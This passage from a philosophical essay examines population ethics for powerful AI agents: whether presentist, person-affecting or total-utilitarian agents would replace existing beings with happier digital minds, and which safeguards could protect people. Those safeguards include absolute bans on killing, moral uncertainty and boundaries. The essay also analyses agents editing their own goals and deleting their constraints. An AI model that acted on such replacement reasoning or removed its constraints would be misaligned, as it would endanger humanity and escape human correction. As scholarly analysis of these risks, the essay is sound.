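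A far-sighted presentist robot would try to prevent this. If it could bind itself before Bob's birth to favour Alice in both choices, Alice would end with 3 instead of 1, and Bob would end with −3. The robot would therefore be willing to sacrifice almost 2 units of Alice's welfare to bind itself. One participant in the discussion asked whether the robot's best move would be to alter itself so that it ignored future people even after they were born. On a strict presentist view it would be, as long as the alteration sacrificed less of Alice's welfare than it gained her.

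In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) finds a similar problem for actualism, which ignores people who never exist. An agent can leave Bob uncreated, which gives Alice a welfare of 3. Or it can make Bob's existence certain and then choose whether Alice gets 2 and Bob 5, or Alice gets 4 and Bob 1. Bob counts once his existence is certain, so an agent that adds up welfare would then prefer the first outcome, which totals 7 rather than 5. The agent foresees that this would leave Alice with 2, so it doesn't create Bob. Alice gets 3, although she is the only person who ever exists and could have had 4.

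The agent might instead choose the best complete plan without considering whether it will follow through. Gustafsson describes another case in which an agent does this, changes its plan at the later choices, and leaves Alice with −1 when she could have had 1. Bob exists in neither outcome, so nobody gains from her loss.

Humans rarely have to worry about how creating new people will change whom they care about, because they create few people, do so slowly, and can't decide in advance not to love a child. An agent that could create thousands of minds a day would keep changing the list of beings it cares about, and it might be able to edit its own goals.

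In the example of the ten beings, a presentist is indifferent between keeping the ten and sharing with 9,900 newcomers. Suppose it shares, and later finds that taking the ten's resources would raise each newcomer's welfare by 0.1. The newcomers would gain 990 in total and the ten would lose 500, so the agent now has a reason to end the ten. If it foresees this, it will protect the ten by refusing to create anyone or by binding itself to keep ignoring the newcomers' welfare.

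### Outcomes that can't be ranked

A common reply to Broome is that two outcomes can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Broome borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French Forces. Perhaps neither option was better, but slightly improving one wouldn't have made it better than the other, as it would have if they had been equally good. On this reply, creating Ann at 5 and creating her at 10 are both incomparable with not creating her, and creating her at 10 can still be better than creating her at 5.

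Broome accepts that this removes the contradiction, but he objects that neutrality then becomes "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition can cancel out a harm. Suppose a man will live to 80. Adding a woman with a modestly good life is neutral, so the new outcome is not worse than the original. Suppose next that the man lives only to 60, but the woman's life improves by more than enough to compensate. This third outcome is better than the second, so it isn't worse than the original either. Yet it differs from the original only in that the man has lost 20 years and a woman has been added, which is supposedly neutral.

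Broome thinks this makes the view useless in practice. Global warming will kill a great many people and change how many are ever born. If the change in numbers is neutral but greedy, it may cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we would have to say global warming is probably not bad. He finds that absurd and gives up the intuition as a claim about goodness.

Greedy neutrality would not protect the ten beings. Suppose every welfare level from 0 to 30 is neutral, and one outcome is better than another only if its total is higher whichever of those levels we subtract from each new life. If we subtract 0, replacing the ten with 10,000 beings at 20 adds 200,000 and loses 500. If we subtract 30, each new being counts as a loss of 10, and replacing the ten is far worse than keeping them. The ranking depends on which level we subtract, so neither option is better. An agent that allows itself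 any option that isn't worse than the others may therefore end the ten beings' lives.

In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) defends incomparability and argues that greediness is an acceptable feature of it. He suggests that two outcomes are incomparable when different people may reasonably prefer different ones. This account is plausible for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but it would give the ten little protection, because an agent could reasonably prefer to replace them.

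Treating the outcomes as incomparable doesn't stop the trades with Ann either, since each of the first two swaps still leads to an outcome that isn't worse than the one before. The agent also needs a rule, such as never accepting an outcome worse than one it has already given up. With that rule it would refuse the second cent, because the result would be worse than Ann at 10, which it had already given up.

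Broome leaves open another way to keep part of the intuition. Perhaps a happy child would make the world better, but a couple has no responsibility to improve it in that way. An agent who accepted this would judge outcomes impersonally and still feel free not to create anyone.

### Conditional reasons and uncertain outcomes

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) blames these difficulties on the assumption that well-being is something to promote. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, which recalls Narveson's point that we have to keep our promises but don't have to make them. On this view, if Ann exists, an agent ought to make her life go well. The agent can meet this requirement by not creating Ann or by creating her with a well-being of 10, but not by creating her with a well-being of 5 when 10 is possible.

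This also gives Frick an answer to the non-identity problem. When choosing between creating Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, we have reason to create whichever person we could do better by. Thornley replies that this principle can't help with the two levers, because Amy already exists by the time an agent reaches the right lever, so the agent is no longer choosing which of two people to create.

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) examine whether a principle about conditional reasons and two rules of inference can support both halves of the asymmetry. They consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence* is more critical, arguing that Frick uses "state-regarding reasons" in two senses.

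On Dasgupta's view, which *Repugnance and replacement* tentatively favours, the agent first discards any outcome that is worse than another with the same people or the same number of people. This removes Ann at 5. From the remaining outcomes, it picks the one that is best for the people who will exist in all of them. The agent might accept a cent to leave Ann uncreated, but it would never accept two cents to create her at 5. This works only if the agent considers all three options together, and a trader would try to prevent that by offering one swap at a time.

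A real agent also has to act without knowing how the lives it creates will turn out. If it accepts the procreation asymmetry, it may have to create nobody, because some lives in any large population will be bad. Thomas (2019) answers in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* that good lives can justify an act without requiring it. For example, it may be permissible to create three people if two would have good lives and one would have a slightly bad life. Pummer similarly thinks that a person's happiness permits us to create them and that only their suffering can require us not to.

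Thomas then shows how to extend such a view to risky choices, using three principles. A theory's verdict should stay the same if we rearrange the possible outcomes while keeping each person's chances of each pair of welfare levels under the two options. It should also stay the same if two people swap places within one outcome, or if we add the same number of exact counterparts for everyone. He proves from these principles that a theory's verdicts when outcomes are certain determine its verdicts when they are uncertain.

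On the view he works out as an example, an agent compares two options by adding up people's welfare. It counts everyone who exists in both options. It also counts people who exist in only one, up to the number that both options have in common. It counts any extra people beyond that number only if their lives would be bad. Under uncertainty, the agent uses expected numbers and expected welfare. If each extra being had a 90% chance of a life at 20 and a 10% chance of a life at −50, the expected welfare would be 13 and the agent could create it. With a 30% chance of the bad life, the expected welfare would be −1, which counts against creating it.

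Under this view, the agent would rather keep the ten and create nobody than replace them with newcomers, because the ten would lose 500 and the newcomers' good lives would count for nothing. But the agent would rather replace the ten than have them share with the newcomers, because ending the ten and spreading their resources among the 9,900 newcomers would give each newcomer 20.2 instead of 20, a total gain of 1,980. The agent prefers keeping to replacing and replacing to sharing, but is indifferent between keeping and sharing.

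Thomas expects this kind of intransitivity and suggests handling it with Condorcet methods, which voting theorists use when majority preferences among candidates form a cycle. The simplest version picks an option that loses to none of the others. Here that option is keeping the ten and creating nobody, so the ten are safe as long as it remains available.

Recent work suggests that consistency may even favour the asymmetry. In a conference talk in July, Nakamura (2026) proposed judging an act partly by how things stood before it. On this view, creating a miserable being is wrong because the agent's judgement would conflict with its judgement once the being existed, while not creating a happy being causes no such conflict. Nakamura argues that the same requirement explains common judgements about non-identity. The proposal relies on a new formal framework, so how much it supports the asymmetry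 depends on whether that framework is acceptable for other reasons.

### Whether consistency leads to total utilitarianism

The formal arguments make it hard to be neutral about creating Ann and also care about her fully as soon as she is sure to exist. An agent that wants to be consistent can drop either attitude. It could come to value new beings as much as existing ones, or it could care only about a fixed list of the beings alive today. An agent with a fixed list never changes its mind about Ann or Bob, so it can't fall into the traps described above. A presentist that can edit its own goals would probably choose the fixed list, because by its present standards total utilitarianism would be a disaster for Alice.

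A critical-level view is also consistent, and so is giving every newcomer a permanent weight of a tenth, as long as the weight doesn't rise when the newcomer comes into existence. Consistency alone therefore doesn't favour total utilitarianism over these alternatives. Each has drawbacks for someone, and the fixed list is perhaps the worst, since an agent that follows it would ignore even the torture of a being created tomorrow.

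An agent that abandons person-affecting ethics because of its paradoxes will face paradoxes in impersonal ethics too. Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion, and attempts to avoid it lead to other problems. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that any ranking that avoids both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion (that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones) while keeping the standard axioms must violate a condition about adding people with zero well-being. Adding one such person might then make the world better or worse.

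A money pump requires someone to trade with, so it would not threaten an agent that controlled everything. Gustafsson's cases require only that an agent expects its concerns to change, so they are a more serious threat to a powerful agent that creates minds. Even so, the agent could protect itself by making a rule and keeping to it, which is a much smaller change than adopting a new ethics.

### Whether "existing" keeps its importance

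In the 2023 exchange about kindness, Oliver Habryka doubted that concern for existing beings would survive reflection, though he didn't argue that it is inconsistent. He expected it to stop making sense to a mind as that mind became more powerful and thought harder about what its concepts meant. He compared it to the idea that a continuous stream of consciousness matters, which may stop making sense once people can copy themselves and edit their memories.

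Habryka thought he would more likely than not end up giving the beings that happened to be alive in 2022 no special consideration over other minds that could have existed. But he was very unsure where reflection would lead, and thought other people's idea of kindness might develop into something he would dislike. An AI might start with roughly the human concept of kindness and end up being kind to some idealised human that no living person resembles.

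Christiano took this as a claim about what humans would do if they thought for long enough, and he doubted that they would collectively lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings in favour of "utilitarian optimization". When Habryka objected to that description, Christiano suggested "impartial" instead, but he still thought "utilitarian" captured the main difference. He said that treating existing and not-yet-created beings alike is central to utilitarianism and very rare elsewhere, and so is refusing to spare even a trillionth of one's resources for those who exist.

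Habryka expected a wiser mind to find the concepts "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" confused, and to feel that it had become kinder, not that it had traded kindness for something else. He compared this to someone from a pre-modern society complaining that future civilisations would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People today don't feel harsh for neglecting the gods, because they no longer think the concept refers to anything real. He denied that he was defending utilitarianism.

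The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks. People stopped making sacrifices to the gods largely because they stopped believing the gods existed, and reflection won't show that the ten beings don't exist. A better comparison would be a distinction that turned out to have unclear boundaries. Suppose an agent stores a million complete minds and has run some for a year, some for a second and some not at all. It may be unclear which of them exist, and an agent that cared only about existing beings would have to draw a line somewhere. That could weaken its confidence in the distinction, but living humans would count as existing wherever it sensibly drew the line.

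Christiano's point about rarity is good evidence about people as they are, but weaker evidence about people who have reflected for a very long time. The nearest thing to a test of long reflection is philosophers, who have argued about possible people for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether creating a happy person is good. This doesn't suggest that reflection reliably leads to the outcome Habryka expected, though fifty years is very short compared with the reflection he had in mind.

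Other participants doubted that a kind mind would reason its way out of kindness. One argued that agents avoid putting themselves through a process if they can predict they will hate the result, so an AI with some kindness would steer its development towards something it still recognised as kind. Another said that a nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible, so the concept of niceness may not be pushed to extremes. Habryka answered that the agent would of course approve of its final values, but that other people might not.

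Another participant found it quite plausible that, after reflection, he would end spare copies of himself to free resources, because he would accept that now. He thought he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die, and he expected many humans and aliens to agree. He added that agents will probably make binding deals before they finish reflecting, so they could still have to act on a concern for existing beings after it had faded.

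## Whether an impersonal utilitarian agent would replace existing beings

If reflection, training or luck produced an agent that accepted total utilitarianism and always acted on it, the agent would rather replace the ten beings in the example than share with them. Philosophers have discussed such cases for decades, mostly to test whether a moral theory is plausible. These cases also help predict what an agent that followed the theory would do, especially if nobody could stop it.

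### From the world-exploder to replacement

Philosophers first aimed the argument at negative utilitarians, who hold that our only duty is to reduce suffering. Karl Popper had suggested that ethics would be clearer if we demanded the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. In reply, R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian would therefore have to say that the ruler ought to use it, but Smart thought we would regard doing so as wicked.

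Popper's two other principles were to tolerate the tolerant and to prevent tyranny. Smart doubted that they would stop the ruler, whom he called the "benevolent world-exploder". Even a kind tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which is a good reason to resist it, but that reason doesn't apply if the ruler uses the weapon and nobody is left to suffer. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, in a 1989 paper also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian of this kind.

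R. N. Smart believed that utilitarians who also count happiness do better here, because they can point to all the happiness in the lives that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, disagrees. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson had described an argument that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. Academics have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's version, which he calls Suboptimal Earth, goes roughly like this:

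1. Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with other sentient beings, such as conscious machines.
2. This would lead to more well-being in total than anything else the person could do, though perhaps only slightly more.
3. According to traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as much total well-being as any available alternative.
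4. So traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill and replace everyone.

Critics add that killing and replacing people would not be right, and conclude that the theory is false. A utilitarian can't answer this argument by citing the happiness of the people killed, because the argument's second step already counts it. In another of Knutsson's cases, the world is a paradise without suffering, and someone can replace its inhabitants with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. A traditional utilitarian has a reason to replace them, but a negative utilitarian does not.

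Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killings harder to excuse. Killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people so that others can enjoy more happiness has no such excuse. His judgement rests partly on his unusual belief that no experience is better than neutral, and he says he has never had one that was. But his comparison doesn't need that belief, and Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts much of it. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, he concedes that objections to negative utilitarianism that have a counterpart against classical utilitarianism do little to show which theory is better.

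Some utilitarians welcome replacement. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and he thinks humans should make way for beings who can live far better lives. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have in mind a peaceful, gradual change. For example, people could stop having children and leave the world to their successors. But a utilitarian agent would choose the gradual method only if it produced at least as much well-being as killing people would. If waiting a century for people to die naturally delayed the creation of enough happy beings, the agent would kill them instead.

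### The paperclip maximiser's resemblance to a utilitarian

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about a powerful AI. Alignment researchers often illustrate the danger of such an AI with Clippy, a machine that turns people into paperclips because it can use their atoms. Carlsmith writes that utilitarianism, in theory and given enough power, is "omnicidal, too", because a total utilitarian can also use those atoms. It might turn them into hedonium, an imagined material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible, since human bodies are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

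Clippy is therefore deadly not only because it is indifferent to welfare, but also because it ranks every arrangement of matter by a single standard, and living people are never the best arrangement. An agent with a much more attractive standard would be deadly for the second reason too.

Carlsmith thinks human ethics contains what he calls niceness, which both agents lack. A nice agent gives some intrinsic weight to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if they use their planet for something the agent finds worthless. This is close to what Christiano calls kindness. Carlsmith doesn't think a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, is as nice as an agent could be. His objections partly concern the preferences of sadists and possible people. If possible people's preferences counted in full, an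 agent would again have reason to replace existing beings with a great many people whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

Carlsmith also emphasises boundaries, such as rights over one's body, home and property. He imagines otherwise ordinary, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips. Most of us would think that this is their own business. A total utilitarian would be upset by the waste, as it would be by someone who watches bad television when Mozart would make him happier. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do with their own things a meddling preference. Theories that rank whole worlds usually lead to such preferences, because what people do with their own things is part of the world being ranked.

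Now suppose these paperclip lovers grow rich by honest trade and eventually use most of the galaxies to make paperclips, while everyone else keeps an ample place to live. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing everyone, and he wouldn't treat the paperclip lovers as invaders. So a person can care a great deal about possible beings' happiness without being willing to kill for it. Carlsmith doesn't claim that other intelligent agents would arrive at this combination, and he says the human version is contested and unsettled in many places.

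### Super-beneficiaries and the resources they would get

The replacement argument assumes that it is possible to create beings with more well-being than the present population. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this will probably become possible. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the example of a "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Shulman and Bostrom use the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do.

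They describe several ways to make one, so their case doesn't depend on any single theory of well-being. Digital minds could need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

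Their pleasures might also be much more intense than ours. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no meal or sexual encounter affects its reproduction as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and an engineer could correct the imbalance. This point about intensity is speculative, and the whole argument assumes that suitably built machines can be conscious or otherwise have well-being.

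Once such beings exist, Shulman and Bostrom write, "a simple utilitarian perspective" implies that we ought to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish" if people are no longer useful. They are describing what the theory implies if everyone complies with it, not recommending it. They warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

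Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find the compromise about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

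The 90% figure has no stated formula, and it depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from wealth. Suppose that value to humans grows with the logarithm of their wealth, with present wealth as the zero point. Each tenfold increase in wealth then adds one unit of value, and cutting humanity's share to a ten-thousandth removes four units. If humanity could otherwise have been 10²⁰ times richer than today, people would keep 16 of 20 units, or 80% of the value. To keep 90%, they would need to have been able to become 10⁴⁰ times richer. But if people ran out of worthwhile things to buy much sooner, as seems likely, the compromise could easily preserve more than 90%.

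Bostrom had proposed an even smaller human share in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered a superintelligent AI that does whatever is morally right and discovers that this means turning everything into hedonium. He suggested that it could set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, and still use about a hundred billion other galaxies for pleasure. He was inclined to prefer this outcome, even though it would not be the morally right one in this scenario.

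Bostrom's remark shows that he is not a simple utilitarian. A utilitarian agent would take the last galaxy too, unless doing so put something more valuable at risk. The reserve protects people only if the agent cares about the fraction of resources it gives up, respects a rule, or has made a deal.

A person-affecting ethics may not protect existing people from super-beneficiaries once those beings exist. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people has no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications of person-affecting principles "drop away" once the new beings exist. Suppose a single super-beneficiary already exists alongside the ten, and could get 2,000 units of welfare from the resources that give the ten 500. A presentist that adds up the welfare of everyone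 alive would then let the ten die, and so would a total utilitarian.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that many of the people who build advanced AI are total utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and that this endangers humanity. Even if they don't want extinction, they may accept some risk of it in return for a chance of an enormous number of blissful AI systems. In his hypothetical scenario, voters decide to keep humans in charge, and utilitarian employees who see this as a terrible loss of future well-being release AI systems that can take over.

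The logical part of the charge is sound, because a total utilitarian who was sure that AI systems would be happy should accept some risk to humanity to create them. Hendrycks also recalls that staff at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life that began on Earth from risks to humans in particular. If happy AI systems replaced everyone, the loss to intelligent life as a whole would be small.

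His evidence about what people in the industry believe is much weaker. The only numbers are guesses by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks roughly 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because AI will be morally better than we are, and about 5% would accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. The people in the 10% may not all be utilitarians, since someone could think AI systems are morally better because they are more honest or less cruel.

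Much of the essay's other evidence consists of personal ties, such as marriages and a shared house, between staff at Anthropic and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. These ties may suggest what someone has read and discussed, but not whether they would risk everyone's life to create happy machines. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

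He also cites people who have written about giving AI systems control, including Adelstein. But Adelstein first wants strong evidence that a system has no hidden goals, and he thinks humans might keep the solar system. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but as Hendrycks notes, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

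In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader praised the essay as a fair statement of why people distrust the movement, but several replies disagreed with it. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists seem almost obsessed with preventing extinction. A utilitarian may want humans to survive and stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing, suffer, or fail to build a good future. Another commenter noted that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would maximise something arbitrary instead of anyone's well-being, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to solve the alignment problem first.

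These are good replies to the suggestion that utilitarians should be relaxed about AI today, but they depend on uncertainties that may later be resolved. If utilitarians learned that AI systems were conscious, happy and reliably utilitarian, the same reasoning would favour replacing existing beings.

A commenter also objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and that slave owners could have rejected impartiality for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry when they ask whether favouring humans over equally conscious digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The comparison is serious for digital minds that already exist, but it has less force for those nobody has created. Slave owners wronged existing people, whereas a person who declines to create happy machines wrongs nobody, at least on Narveson's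 view.

Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who want intelligence or energy use to grow and regard AI systems as humanity's natural heirs. He quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction would be acceptable if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Someone who wants more intelligence, whether or not anyone is happy, has an impersonal aim but isn't a utilitarian. Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous because they sound compassionate and, by Critch's guesses, are more common.

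### Eigenism

As an alternative, the essay recommends its author's own theory, set out in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026). *Eigenism* proposes that an agent should add up everyone's well-being, weighted by how closely each being is connected to the agent's own pattern of information. The agent maximises the sum of c · w, where c is connectedness and w is well-being. A parent, for example, would give their child a high weight and a stranger a lower one. The theory treats identity as a matter of degree because an AI can copy itself, branch and merge.

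If every being had a fixed weight, whether the agent shared with the ten would depend on whom it resembled. Suppose its connectedness is 0.5 to each of the ten and 0.1 to each newcomer. Sharing is worth 250 + 19,800 = 20,050 and replacing is worth 20,000, so the ten narrowly survive. If the agent is an AI and the newcomers are more like it, the weights might be reversed. Sharing would then be worth 99,050 and replacing 100,000, so the agent would replace the ten. Following Eigenism gives a human reason to protect humanity but may lead an AI to prefer its own copies.

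The theory seems more complicated than this because it divides concern among similar beings, so many barely happy strangers don't outweigh a flourishing community by sheer numbers. This protects the community from 10,000 newcomers at a welfare of 20, but perhaps not from super-beneficiaries who are happier than its ten members.

Dividing concern among copies also leads to strange results. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, published in Adelstein's newsletter, describes a case in which a googol of copies of a man called John are already suffering. Creating another 100 quadrillion would then be hardly bad, since the copies share the concern that John already receives. If the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of us, it may follow that nobody on Earth matters. According to the critique, the theory also has the problems of average utilitarianism.

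Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the theory might justify favouring people of one's own sex or nation, since people tend to be more closely connected to them. According to one commenter, an example in Hendrycks's paper gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. But the theory would be risky to give to an agent that doesn't resemble us much, because the agent would protect beings according to how much they resemble it.

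### Replies when nobody can resist

Most utilitarians would answer that killing everyone would never be the best choice in practice. Knutsson lists reasons that apply to traditional and negative utilitarians alike. Agents usually achieve more by accommodating other people's wishes than by fighting them. The plan might also fail, and an AI meant to fill the universe with happiness might fill it with suffering instead. He thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best for a traditional utilitarian.

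Practical reasons of this kind are stronger than they look, because existing people use so little. Suppose that killing everyone would let the agent create a fraction f more well-being, but would add a probability p of ruining the whole project. Suppose also that if the agent spares people, there is a probability q that they will ruin it. For small numbers, the agent spares them when

p > q + f.

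If f is a billionth, the upper end of Christiano's guess, and people are harmless, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that killing them backfires is enough reason for the agent to spare them. For example, the agent might worry that its digital minds only seem conscious and that people are the only beings who really are.

But these reasons get weaker as the agent learns more and becomes more powerful. It can keep people alive while it investigates consciousness, and kill them once it is satisfied. If nobody can punish it or help it, and it has little left to learn, p may eventually fall below even a billionth. The benefit of using people's resources then outweighs the reasons to keep them alive. Smart's remark about tyranny also applies here, because a reason that depends on later consequences no longer holds when those consequences are absent.

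One practical reason not to replace existing beings applies even if they can't resist. Some philosophers think that an agent should treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do elsewhere. Knutsson describes an argument that, in a very large universe, an agent that kills everyone should expect more agents with other values to do things it disapproves of. The harm, by the agent's own standards, could be large even if it rules its own planet. But the argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on an estimate, which the agent could revise, of how distant agents behave.

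Utilitarians also appeal to rules. They argue that because people are biased and miscalculate, they may do more good by becoming people who would never murder than by working out each case. Knutsson replies that this doesn't change what makes an act right, so killing everyone could still be right even if a good person would refuse to do it. He adds that it might be best for at least one person, such as a president, to be prepared to kill everyone when the stakes are high enough.

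The case for rules is even weaker for a superintelligent agent, because it makes fewer mistakes than people do and doesn't need others to trust it. It might still follow a rule it acquired when it was less powerful. But if it kept the rule only because rules produce good results, it would drop the rule once it was confident that breaking it would produce better ones.

Moral uncertainty may do more to protect existing beings. An agent that thinks total utilitarianism is probably true can still give some credence to a view, such as presentism, on which killing the ten is a terrible loss. Shulman and Bostrom say that the result depends on how the agent handles this uncertainty. In the example, total utilitarianism ranks replacing above sharing by 1,500 units of welfare, while presentism ranks it below sharing by 500. If the agent multiplies these differences by its credence in each theory, it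 shares only if its credence in presentism is above 75%. If it instead lets each theory control resources in proportion to its credence, a 1% credence in presentism is enough, since the ten need only 1% of the resources.

This reasoning holds even if other agents have no power, but only if the agent remains uncertain and handles its uncertainty in the right way. An agent that became virtually certain of total utilitarianism would stop protecting the ten. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set something aside for existing humans, but acknowledge that some methods of handling uncertainty would lead it to spend everything on super-beneficiaries.

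### Absolute constraints

Side constraints are the most direct protection against an agent nobody can stop. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems never to do certain things, whatever the benefits. His example is a choice between making a hundred humans happy and using the same resources to make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier, for 100,000 times as much total happiness. An AI with an absolute duty not to kill could judge the super-beneficiaries' world better and still not kill the humans.

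Developers might instead train the AI to believe that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks this belief would be false and that a clever system might find that out. If developers made the belief too firm to change, it would distort the AI's other beliefs. The AI might conclude that human DNA is what makes people valuable, and replace humans with unconscious creatures that have human DNA. This is a good objection to teaching an AI a false theory of value, but it doesn't show that an AI that cares more about existing people is making a mistake it could discover.

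An absolute ban on killing is hard to apply to risk, because almost anything an agent does has some chance of killing someone. Barrington's agent calculates the expected number of killings and rounds it, so that it can ignore very small risks. Suppose it rounds to the nearest tenth. If driving to the supermarket has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, the expected number rounds to zero and the agent may drive. A one-in-ten-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.8 expected killings, so the agent must not take it. An agent that ignored all tiny probabilities would take both risks.

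Barrington suggests that the agent should round more finely after it has already taken some risk, to stop it from dividing one certain killing into a hundred acts with a 1% risk each. He also warns about loopholes. For example, an AI that is forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

The rounding rule makes the agent inconsistent by the usual standards. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. It has 100 chambers and one bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, many people will die unless he pulls the trigger. If it isn't, pulling the trigger only frightens her. The rule rounds the 1% risk of killing Amber to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger for the sake of the others. But if he knew whether the bullet was in the first chamber, he should refuse either way. Barrington thinks this is reasonable for someone who cares about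 duties as well as outcomes. Awkwardly, though, it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber. A powerful agent might likewise avoid finding out whether its plans kill people. Deliberately replacing people is a clearer case, because the agent knows it will kill them.

Some researchers expect advanced agents to abandon such constraints, because an agent that doesn't maximise expected value can end up with less of it. Barrington answers that training can reward an AI for respecting its duties rather than for producing good outcomes. Developers could also build one part that looks for the best plan and another that vetoes plans with unacceptable risks, so that the first part learns not to propose them.

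This answer is convincing during training, but less so once an AI can rewrite itself. An impersonal agent might well want to remove its constraint, because it would judge that the constraint prevents a much better world. Barrington's treatment of risk could help. If the agent's duty covers its own future acts, it would also forbid deleting the constraint, since the deletion would make billions of killings likely. It is unknown whether training can reliably produce a duty with this scope.

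### Maximising and impersonality

The danger an agent poses to existing beings depends on whether it is impersonal or person-affecting and, separately, on whether it maximises the good or accepts a ban on killing. The table shows what each kind of agent would do in the example of the ten beings, and in a case where it can save five existing people only by killing a sixth. The person-affecting agents in the table are presentists.

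| | Maximises the good | Accepts a ban on killing |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Replaces the ten; kills one to save five | Shares with the ten; lets the five die |
| Person-affecting | Spares the ten; kills one to save five | Spares the ten; lets the five die |

Both maximisers would kill if doing so increased the total they maximise. The impersonal one has a further reason to kill, because it also counts the happiness of possible beings as a gain. Only an agent that is both maximising and impersonal would replace the ten existing beings, so removing either feature would save them.

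The ban on killing protects the ten more securely than person-affecting maximisation does. A person-affecting maximiser may spare them only until someone, perhaps the agent itself, creates super-beneficiaries. The ban still protects them after that, and it also constrains an impersonal agent that thinks replacing them would be better.

A ban on killing gives people only limited protection, because it doesn't oblige the agent to feed anyone. The agent might take the land and sunlight that people depend on and regard itself as having only let them die. Carlsmith's boundaries would forbid this, because they protect people's property as well as their lives. But an impersonal agent that respected everyone's life and property could still offer people attractive reasons not to have children, wait for the last of them to die of old age, and use what they left behind. Humanity would then be gone,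 yet a strict presentist would have no complaint on behalf of the people who lived out their lives.

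## How agents of each kind would deal with others

Most agents have rivals who can resist them, so they have to choose between fighting and making a deal. An agent's ethics affects which offers it will accept and whether others can believe its promises.

### Half for certain or a chance of everything

Suppose a rival offers a total utilitarian agent half the resources of a galaxy. The agent could instead fight for the whole galaxy, with a 60% chance of winning. It thinks twice as many happy beings are twice as good, so it values the offer at 50% of the galaxy and the fight at 60%, minus any losses from fighting. The agent fights unless those losses are more than a tenth of the galaxy's value.

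Suppose the rival makes the same offer to an agent that cares only about existing beings, and that 1% of the galaxy is enough to give them everything they could benefit from. This agent accepts, because half the galaxy satisfies it completely, while a fight carries a 40% risk of getting nothing. It would accept 1% for the same reason.

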